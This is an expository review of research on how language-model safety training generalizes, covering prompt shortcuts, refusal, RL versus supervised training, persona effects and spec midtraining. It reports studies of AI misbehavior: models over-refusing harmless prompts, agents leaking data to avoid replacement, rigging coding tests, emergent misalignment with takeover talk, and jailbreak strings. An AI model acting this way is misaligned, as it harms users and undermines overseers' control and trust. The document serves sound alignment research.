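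Making the model more inclined to refuse does not close the gap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles, but steering along them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The model needs a closer link between refusal and its own representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that aims to strengthen this link by training the harmfulness and refusal directions to act together, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the response. The paper reports better safety with no loss of general ability. The method still depends on how accurately the model represents harm, so the model would still refuse a request that it wrongly represents as harmful.

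## Does reinforcement learning pick up prompt shortcuts as supervised training does?

The experiments on feature choice so far all used supervised training. Developers also train safety policies by reinforcement learning. This might seem to offer some protection against shortcuts, because a policy that tries many responses has more chances to encounter cases where a shortcut fails.

In reinforcement learning, the policy samples its own responses, but the prompts come from a collection the developer assembled beforehand. If every prompt with "bomb" in that collection is harmful and every other prompt is harmless, a policy that refuses every prompt containing the word earns the same reward as one that refuses based on harm, however many responses it samples. Reinforcement learning could still have an indirect effect by making the policy more likely to learn one of two equally rewarded rules.

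### Extractability and counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) experimented on supervised classifiers in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They wanted to explain why BERT fails on HANS even though a simple classifier can identify who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. They proposed that two quantities determine whether a fine-tuned classifier relies on the target feature: how extractable that feature is compared with the spurious one, and the share of training examples that count against the spurious feature.

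In one task, Lovering and colleagues trained models to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The word "ever" needs a negation in the right place, so "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The target feature is whether the negation governs "ever", and the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a negation at all. The grammatical sentence has both features, while the ungrammatical one has only the spurious feature, so it is a counterexample to the shortcut. They started with training sets in which every sentence had either both features or neither, so the shortcut always worked. They then added counterexamples, which made up between 0.1% and 50% of the training set. Sentences with only the target feature never appeared in training.

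They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to transmit a feature's value for every example to someone who already has the model's representations. To compute it, they divided the examples into blocks and trained a classifier on the first block to detect the feature. The classifier then predicted the feature in the next block, at a cost for each example of

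−log₂ q

bits, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A blind guess (q = 0.5) costs one bit, while a confident correct prediction (q = 0.9) costs only 0.15. The procedure repeats with a classifier trained on all the blocks so far, and the MDL is the total cost. A feature that the classifier learns to detect from a few examples has a low MDL. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) compares the spurious feature s with the target feature t, and a ratio below 1 means that the target is harder to extract.

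Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of this kind and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which each classifier became nearly perfect. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the classifier needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was clearly easier to extract than the spurious feature, the classifiers relied on the target even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that extractability causes which feature a classifier uses, because they compared different features and did not change the extractability of any one feature.

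### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the experiment with a policy in place of the classifier. They used GPT-2, which they trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each prompt was the opening of an IMDb film review with a short prefix, and the policy had to continue the review. If the target feature was present, it earned reward for a positive continuation, and otherwise for a negative one. The reward was

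R(x, y) = M(x + y) if t is present, and −M(x + y) if t is absent

where M is the score that a separate sentiment model gave to the prompt and continuation together. The sentiment model judged only the tone of the text. Which tone the prompt called for depended on the target feature by definition, so any reliance on the spurious feature was the policy's own prompt shortcut and did not come from a mistaken reward.

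In one task the target feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 and the spurious feature was the word "review". Cruz and colleagues tested each policy on four sets of prompts:

- "both", such as "8/10 review:", where the right continuation is positive
- "neither", such as "3/10:", where it is negative
- spurious-only, such as "3/10 review:", where it is negative and the shortcut gives the wrong answer
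- target-only, such as "8/10:", where it is positive and the shortcut again gives the wrong answer

As in the classifier experiment, target-only prompts appeared only in the tests. A fraction p of the training prompts were spurious-only, and the rest were split evenly between "both" and "neither". A policy that follows the shortcut is therefore right on a fraction 1 − p of the training prompts.

The results followed the same pattern as supervised training. On the tasks where the target was easiest to extract, the policy got high reward on spurious-only prompts whatever the value of p. On the other three tasks, it needed counterexamples, and the table converts the required share into counts for a hypothetical training set of 10,000 prompts.

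| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Share p needed | Counterexamples | Prompts that fit the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" rather than "movie" | The article "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

These counts are based on the assumption that the effect depends on the share of counterexamples. The Qwen experiments suggested that the absolute number matters more, and Cruz and colleagues trained on 24,576 prompts, so their 1% was about 246 prompts rather than 100. Either way, the number needed varies widely between shortcuts. About a hundred well-chosen prompts may be enough to break one, while several hundred fail to break another.

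The last row also doesn't establish that the policy learned the target feature. With p = 0.5, only a quarter of the training prompts have that feature, so a policy that always writes negative continuations is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one that follows the dash. It also scores well on spurious-only prompts, where a negative continuation is correct. Cruz and colleagues observed a sharp drop in reward on the "both" prompts in this task, and suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. If so, the 5,000 counterexamples stopped the policy from following the dash but did not teach it to count spaces.

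A safety policy could fail in the same way. If harmfulness is hard to extract from the prompt, and harmless requests with alarming words greatly outnumber the harmful ones, the policy may learn to help with everything.

Supervised classifiers in Lovering and colleagues' experiments also made more errors on "both" examples when counterexamples were very common, but the effect was much smaller. A plausible reason is that supervised training gives the model the right output for every example, however rare. Reinforcement learning scores only what the policy generates, so a policy that has almost stopped generating positive continuations has few chances to be rewarded for one.

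Reinforcement learning also did worse on target-only prompts. More counterexamples improved results on these prompts too in the rating task, but not in most of the tasks with hard-to-extract targets. The policy may have learned a separate response for each of the three kinds of prompt in training, which left it without a rule for the fourth. Cruz and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler experiment, in which a small transformer read ten digits and had to write an increasing or a decreasing sequence. When the target was hard to extract, the transformer did worse on target-only prompts than supervised models had done on similar tasks. In safety training, target-only prompts are harmful requests in innocent wording. A developer who adds only harmless requests with alarming words may reduce over-refusal, but the policy may still comply with these harmful requests as often as before.

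The experiment was small and used an old model, GPT-2. The main results come from a version with about 124 million parameters, though a larger version and a second set of tasks about toxicity gave similar results. Each task had one target and one spurious feature, whereas real prompts contain many possible cues. The correlation with extractability is based on six tasks. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the policy did badly on "neither" prompts, which they took as a sign that training had failed. This is reasonable, but the thresholds in the table therefore describe only the runs that worked, and reinforcement learning may be less reliable in practice than they imply.

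Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger, more recent model. The closest study is *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO and with KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The study trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted cues. In one task, either 10% or 90% of the correct answers mentioned an irrelevant date, and the rejected answers never did.

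Shuieh and colleagues found that DPO and KTO were more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic, but less accurate on most questions about a document (roughly 30–34% against 40–48%). Raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes barely changed it or even raised it. Larger models may have been more robust, though the paper describes this result as inconclusive. Most of the cues were in the responses, which makes them closer to reward shortcuts, and the policy doesn't generate new responses during training with DPO or KTO. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a large policy trained by reinforcement learning would follow a cue in the prompt.

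### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

Other research seems to contradict Cruz and colleagues. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which it must combine four card values to make 24. Under the rules in the training prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test prompt, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Both methods started from the same model, which solved 11.5% of the changed games. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 15.0%, while further supervised training lowered it to 3.4%.

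The difference was larger in a navigation task. The model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised training. Much of the gap between the methods in these tests comes from supervised training lowering accuracy, because reinforcement learning raised it by only 3.5 points in the card game and 11 in navigation.

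These tasks contain a prompt shortcut, although Chu and colleagues did not describe it as one. Since face cards always count as 10 in training, the model can ignore the sentence in the prompt that gives their value.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompts renamed the commands, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. After supervised training on bare answers, the models solved none of the puzzles with renamed commands. Lin and colleagues then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old commands. One of the models now solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions.

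To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training. For each example, they drew four random words, used them as the commands and explained them in the prompt. The table gives success rates in percent, and the rates for the renamed puzzles are averages over three sets of new commands.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, renamed | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, renamed |
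|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| Supervised, answers only, varied commands | 91 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 100 | 58 | 99 | 32 |
| Supervised, with reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 43 | 19 |

Reinforcement learning did much better on the renamed puzzles than supervised training on bare answers, apparently without varied commands. But the models trained with reinforcement learning also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Compared with supervised training on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning was somewhat better for Qwen and worse for Llama, which never learned even the ordinary puzzles well. Varied commands made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of method. These commands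 serve as counterexamples to the shortcut of ignoring the instructions, and counterexamples worked here as they did for Lovering and colleagues.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noting that reinforcement learning usually uses far more data. In their mathematics training, it sampled eight responses per prompt, while supervised training used one correct response. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on non-mathematical reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and the ordinary supervised model scored lower. Supervised training on about 39,000 correct responses nearly matched reinforcement learning, and training on about 138,000 responses matched it. About 98,000 of those responses ended in a wrong answer, but they probably helped because many still contained useful steps. The best supervised model outperformed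 reinforcement learning, but it still depended on reinforcement learning because 90% of its examples came from a model already trained that way.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, also attribute much of the advantage to the origin of the data. They rewrote training responses to resemble what the model would produce, and supervised training on these generalized better than DPO. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the length of training mattered. A 14-billion-parameter model gained little outside mathematics from one pass through a set of worked solutions, but after eight passes its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. The dispute continues, and the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on both sides, including a finding that some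 reported improvements over the usual sequence of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning came from software bugs.

Almost all of this evidence concerns tasks with checkable answers, and better generalization on those tasks may not extend to safety. Ren and colleagues' models became better at science and coding but also more likely to answer harmful requests, often after writing in their reasoning that the purpose was educational. Safety dropped much more when the training data included reasoning than when it contained only final solutions.

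### Staying close to the starting model

A theoretical argument also supports reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that among all the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the starting model, measured by KL divergence. This happens even without an explicit KL penalty, because the policy learns only from responses it already produces with some probability.

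Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with full instructions 60% of the time, a curt refusal 30% of the time, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative 10% of the time. If any refusal earns a reward of 1 and the instructions earn 0, the full-reward policy closest to the original model in KL divergence never gives the instructions and keeps the three-to-one ratio between the refusals. It refuses curtly 75% of the time and offers an alternative 25% of the time, with a divergence of log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Supervised training on demonstrations that always offer an alternative would make the model offer one every time, with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest full-reward policy.

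Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. At the same accuracy on new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot much less with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed supervised labels for the image task that were as close as possible to the starting model, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from staying close to the starting model, which supervised training can also do. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but forgetting had a weaker correlation with KL divergence (0.52), and in some cases a model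 moved further from its starting point and forgot less.

A policy that forgets less has not necessarily learned the right feature. If every harmful training prompt contains "bomb" and no harmless one does, a policy that refuses because of the word and a policy that refuses because of the harm can give identical responses to every training prompt. They are then equally far from the starting model on those prompts, so a preference for the closest solution does not favor either. Nor does the explicit KL penalty in the standard training objective, which developers also compute on the training prompts. Something else must determine which policy training produces, and Cruz and colleagues' results suggest that it is extractability.

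On other prompts, staying close to the starting model preserves that model's behavior. If the starting model answered questions about killing a Linux process, the trained model will probably still answer them, which limits over-refusal. It will probably also still comply with any innocently worded harmful requests that the starting model complied with.

Lin and colleagues' results illustrate both possibilities, since their starting models already followed instructions to some extent. Adding the strongest KL penalty they tested to supervised training on bare answers raised Llama's success on renamed Sokoban puzzles from zero to 43%, but lowered its success on ordinary ones from 92% to 78%. The same penalty had almost no effect on Qwen's success on the renamed puzzles, whereas training with varied commands had brought both models to 88%. The penalty could preserve a model's existing tendency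 to follow instructions, but it was much less effective than training on examples in which ignoring the instructions led to a wrong answer.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) provides some evidence that reinforcement learning makes more use of features already present in the base model. The study identified internal features that seemed to account for a trained model's success on new tasks. Switching them off in the trained model lowered its performance, and amplifying them in the base model raised that model's performance. Greater use of existing features is helpful if they are the right ones for the task.

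However, reinforcement learning sometimes removes habits learned in supervised training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a model's accuracy after supervised training had almost no correlation with its accuracy after later reinforcement learning. A model first trained on just eight deliberately corrupted examples, which taught the form of an answer without sound reasoning, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% without any supervised training. But Chu and colleagues found that when a model had too much supervised training on the card game, reinforcement learning could not restore its ability to handle new card values, and the model kept applying the old ones.

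Whether reinforcement learning removes a habit probably depends on whether the habit lowers reward during training. Bad reasoning produces wrong answers, which earn less reward, so reinforcement learning tends to remove it. Counting every face card as 10 gave the right answer in every training game, so there was no penalty to correct it. Similarly, if every prompt containing the word "bomb" in the reinforcement learning data were harmful, training would not correct a habit of refusing whenever that word appeared.

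## What changes when training shapes a way of behaving and not a label?

If an NLI classifier has learned that "not" means contradiction, the worst result is a wrong label on some sentence pairs. A policy can go wrong in far more ways, because for every prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible responses of 200 tokens.

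One training example can therefore teach a policy much more than it can teach a classifier. A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A demonstration of a good response carries far more, because supervised fine-tuning computes a loss for each token and adds them up:

−log π(y|x) = −[ log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Suppose a user wants to burn out a wasp nest under the roof, and the training demonstration explains the fire risk and recommends a safer method. Unlike the label "unsafe", the demonstration contains advice, a level of bluntness, a degree of confidence and an attitude to the user's plan.

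The example is still ambiguous, even with the extra information. The model might learn from it to recommend other methods for wasp nests, to warn about household hazards, or to speak up whenever a user proposes something rash. This is underspecification, as with the lexical overlap heuristic in MultiNLI, but here some of the rules that fit the example also apply to prompts unrelated to wasps. Preference training adds to the ambiguity because the recorded choice does not include the annotator's reasons.

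### From refusals to safe completions

For several years, the target of safety training was close to a label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to learn a refusal boundary, complying fully or refusing outright depending on the user's intent. Although a refusal is text, the decision to refuse was binary, so a model could make it as a classifier would, by detecting signs of bad intent in the prompt.

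Yuan and colleagues consider training a model to either comply or refuse a strong defense against openly malicious prompts but a brittle one when the prompt obscures the user's intent. It is especially unsuited to dual-use requests, where the same answer can serve harmless and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project or building explosives. The prompt reads the same in all three cases, so a classifier could not determine the right answer from it. Training the model to give a yes or no anyway probably encourages it to rely on whatever cues the prompt happens to contain.

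In GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced this approach with safe completion, which rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy. A model trained this way might explain in general terms how fireworks ignite but leave out the details someone would need to build a bomb. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described controlled experiments and a comparison with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It found that the models trained with safe completion were safer, especially on dual-use prompts, had less severe failures, and were much more helpful overall.

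Safe completion reduces the reward for some prompt shortcuts. Suppose the word "ignite" usually appears with bad intent in the training prompts. If refusal is the correct response to bad intent, a policy that refuses whenever the word appears will score well. If a careful partial answer scores higher than a refusal, the same policy loses reward even when the intent is bad. The word may still trigger a vaguer answer or an unnecessary warning, but this is a smaller error than a refusal. However, the developer must judge whole responses for harmful detail, which is harder than checking whether the model refused.

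### Does safety training still teach a classifier?

Training that shapes a way of behaving may still teach a model little more than how to assign a label. According to the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, safety training mainly teaches a model an implicit classifier. The model can already carry out requests, so it only has to learn which ones to refuse and how to word a refusal. This hypothesis is narrower than the superficial alignment hypothesis that Lambert rejects, because it concerns only safety. Someone could accept it and still believe that later training greatly improves a model's reasoning. If it is correct, the findings about shortcuts apply to chat models almost unchanged, because each chat model contains the kind of classifier that NLP researchers studied.

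Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for a view like this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They started with the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and changed only its final linear layer, which turns the model's last internal representation into a score for each possible next token. They trained this layer to imitate the next-token probabilities of Llama 2-Chat, the version that Meta had trained to be helpful and safe. The altered model still processes the prompt exactly as the base model does, so the new layer can only choose different words from the same representation.

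The table compares the three versions at two sizes. The harm score rates responses to openly harmful requests, and lower is better. The last two columns give the percentages of math problems solved and of factual questions answered truthfully and informatively.

| Model | Harm score | Math | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.84 | 3.7 | 34 |
| 7B, new final layer | 1.00 | 14.0 | 66 |
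| 7B, chat | 1.00 | 23.0 | 68 |
| 13B, base | 4.34 | 6.6 | 23 |
| 13B, new final layer | 1.00 | 22.6 | 55 |
| 13B, chat | 1.00 | 32.4 | 71 |

The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety but only part of the improvement in math. Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and that the new layer reproduced these early differences almost perfectly. In a response to a harmful request, these are the tokens in which the model starts to refuse or comply. The model's math and truthfulness scores did not collapse, so the new layer was not making it refuse everything. The base model's representation must therefore already distinguish openly harmful requests from ordinary questions, which fits the evidence that chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

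The experiment has the same limitation as a hypothesis-only test. Chen and colleagues showed that a shallow change is enough to get a perfect safety score on this benchmark, but they did not show that Meta's training made only a shallow change. The benchmark is also easy, because its requests are so plainly harmful that a rule based on alarming words might do as well as a rule based on harm.

Llama 2-Chat also dates from 2023, when models were still usually trained to either comply or refuse. A good answer to the firework question needs judgment throughout about which details to include, and Chen and colleagues' new layer was worse at reproducing the later parts of a response. The implicit-classifier view is therefore more plausible for models trained on refusals than for models trained to give safe completions.

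### Examples as evidence about a character

In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad behavior in one narrow setting leads to bad behavior in unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. In conversations that were not about programming, the models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, so a cue in the programming prompts can't explain the change. If safety training only taught a model to sort prompts, training on a narrow task should mainly affect prompts that resemble it.

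Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this by what a model learns in pretraining. It learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, so it can write as many different characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant and whose lines the model writes when it answers a user. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant, and we can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character would respond to this prompt in this way.

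The rule for updating odds makes the idea more exact. Consider just two possibilities, that the Assistant is a careful character or a careless one. After training on examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the odds are

P(careful) / P(careless) × [ P(y₁|x₁, careful) / P(y₁|x₁, careless) ] × … × [ P(yₙ|xₙ, careful) / P(yₙ|xₙ, careless) ]

where the first fraction is the odds before training, and each bracket is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable one response is under the two characters. Suppose the odds start at 19 to 1 in favor of a careful character. The developer then trains the model on code with security holes that the user did not ask for, and a careless character is three times as likely to write such code.

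| Examples so far | Odds, careful to careless | Probability of a careful character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 19 to 3 | 86% |
| 2 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| 3 | 19 to 27 | 41% |

After training on three examples of careless code, a model is more likely to have a careless character than a careful one. That character also leads it to give careless medical and financial advice. A text classifier has no character to revise, so a mislabeled film review can only affect how it labels other texts.

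The numbers are only an illustration, because training adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent and does not calculate odds, and a thousand examples of the same coding habit are far from a thousand independent pieces of evidence. The calculation is still useful for predicting which way a model will change. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds, and that then stated that the United States has 38 states. Nothing about birds implies that number, but both the names and the number would be natural for someone writing in the nineteenth century.

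The model's internal features provide more direct evidence. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature that was more active in versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Amplifying it made the model's behavior worse, and suppressing it made the behavior better.

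If pretraining supplies the characters, some trace of them should exist before safety training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for one in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They studied OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions saved during pretraining. They had the model continue text about a man called Alex, whom the prompt described as either intending harm or harmless. They used the two sets of continuations to compute a steering direction for evil, which they call a persona vector. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humor.

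Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the humor vector took much longer to develop than the evil one. Vectors taken from the model at this early stage still steered the finished chat model. DPO, the preference training that followed supervised fine-tuning, weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors but did not remove it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training adjusts how strongly the model expresses traits that pretraining created. Their experiments do not prove that safety training works by moving the model along these vectors, since the vectors could remain in a chat model even if safety training never used them.

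Some behavior looks more like a shortcut than a character. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. They guess that the model was trying to combine two incompatible pictures of the Assistant, one who expects trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. A simpler explanation is a prompt shortcut, in which the form of the question triggers the word "No" whatever the sum is.

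Nonsense strings raise a similar difficulty. Researchers can use optimization to find strings that make a model comply with a harmful request, and it is hard to see why such a string would be evidence that the Assistant is a malicious character. Marks and colleagues answer that the strings make the response begin with words such as "Sure, here's", after which compliance is the most plausible continuation. This explanation fits their theory, but it fits the implicit-classifier view just as well, since Chen and colleagues also found that the first few tokens mattered most. Marks and colleagues add that their evidence from the model's internals may be biased, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that later training creates.

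It is also unclear how readily training picks a trait of character over a surface feature. Traits such as lying did poorly when tested against other features in Qwen3-1.7B, but the model was sorting passages in those tests, so they are only indirect evidence about how training shapes its own responses. A policy probably has both local habits and general traits, and a given set of training data may strengthen either.

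### Changing what an example implies

Developers can influence what a model learns without changing the responses they train it on. Inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues described in 2025, changes the training prompts so that they ask for the unwanted behavior. For example, developers can train a model on the same insecure code but have the user explicitly request it. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained this way does not become broadly misaligned. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

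In the odds calculation, inoculation changes the likelihood ratio. A careful programmer who is asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a security scanner, will write it about as readily as a careless one. Each example then multiplies the odds by about 1, so they stay at 19 to 1 however many examples the developer uses. But the prompt has to make the two characters almost equally likely to write the code. If a careless character were still 1.1 times as likely to write it, and each example counted as independent evidence, 31 examples would make the odds even.

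Another explanation of inoculation does not involve characters. Every inoculated training prompt contains a request for insecure code, so the model may learn to write such code only when it sees that request. Inoculation would then work by giving the model a harmless shortcut, which has no effect on prompts without the request. Training with a distinctive phrase that gives no excuse for the insecure code could help distinguish the two explanations. The phrase should work if inoculation only attaches the behavior to a cue, but not if inoculation changes what the code implies about the Assistant.

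A developer can also try to change how a model interprets examples before it sees them. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of this. Documents about an assistant can therefore affect how a model behaves when it plays that assistant.

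*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) builds a training method on this effect. Some companies have a written statement of how their models should behave and why. OpenAI calls this a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls it a constitution. In model spec midtraining, the developer generates a large set of documents that discuss the statement, then trains the model on them after pretraining and before training on any demonstrations. Li and colleagues reason that the demonstrations underspecify the intended behavior, and the documents explain what the demonstrations are meant to teach.

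Li and colleagues illustrated this with conversations in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste for certain cheeses. They wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by support for America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

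The first model came to prefer affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, only the documents could have caused the difference. Documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect, so the conversations also mattered. Inspecting those conversations could not have revealed which value the model would learn from them. A model that picks up a bad explanation from some other source could be just as hard to detect.

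Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the tests, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The demonstrations were all short, single-question conversations, so they looked nothing like the tests. The spec discussed why fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

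Li and colleagues reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B by midtraining the models before training them on demonstrations. A method based on deliberative alignment, which uses demonstrations with written reasoning about the spec but no midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Midtrained models also needed 10 to 60 times less demonstration data to reach the same result. Pretraining similarly reduced the number of exceptions that Tu and colleagues' classifiers needed. However, the advantage of midtraining may disappear with enough data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 demonstrations, written reasoning without midtraining also brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero.

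They also tested what a spec should contain. A spec that only listed rules led some models to reinterpret their safety policies as a justification for harmful actions. With Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the spec broke each rule into many subrules and 2% when it explained the reasons for the rules. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and zero. So the models sometimes followed the wording of a rule but missed its purpose, and explaining the purpose did more to prevent this than adding subrules.

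OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. The researchers trained a model on documents, taken from work by Tice and colleagues, that depict AI systems behaving badly. The model became less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. It also didn't carry over to more realistic tests in chats and agent tasks, where training on documents about well-behaved AI systems gave about the same results as training on documents about badly behaved ones.

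The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues' documents explained the specific demonstrations that followed, while the documents in OpenAI's experiment were about AI systems in general. But Li and colleagues did not test whether their effect survives the long period of reinforcement learning that most current models go through. Their results are therefore good evidence that background knowledge can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but weaker evidence that it will still determine how a finished model behaves.

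### How far does good behavior spread?

If three bad examples can change a model's overall character, good examples might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They generated conversations designed to call for one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in one of twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with a rubric for grading the response. In one engineering example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter within 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. The rubric rewards the least risky workable plan.

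These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was the company's standard mixture. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran both models on 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built for their own purposes, covering topics including deception, reward hacking, safety and health advice. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

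The most informative version used only conversations about health for the 5%. This model improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them far from health, which would not be expected if training had taught only rules about medical advice. In one, the model has to write code to pass tests that it cannot pass honestly, and the share of cases in which it did not cheat rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A further control shows that the rewards, not the conversations themselves, caused the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, compared with seven for the original rewards.

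A general increase in caution could explain some of this. Many of the rubrics reward admitting uncertainty and avoiding risk, and many alignment tests penalize overconfidence and recklessness, so a model could improve on both by becoming more cautious. The new model did refuse more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversations, where some of the refusals are probably over-refusals. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models had answered, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. More caution may also have improved those answers, though it would not easily explain why a model solves a programming problem properly instead of rigging the test.

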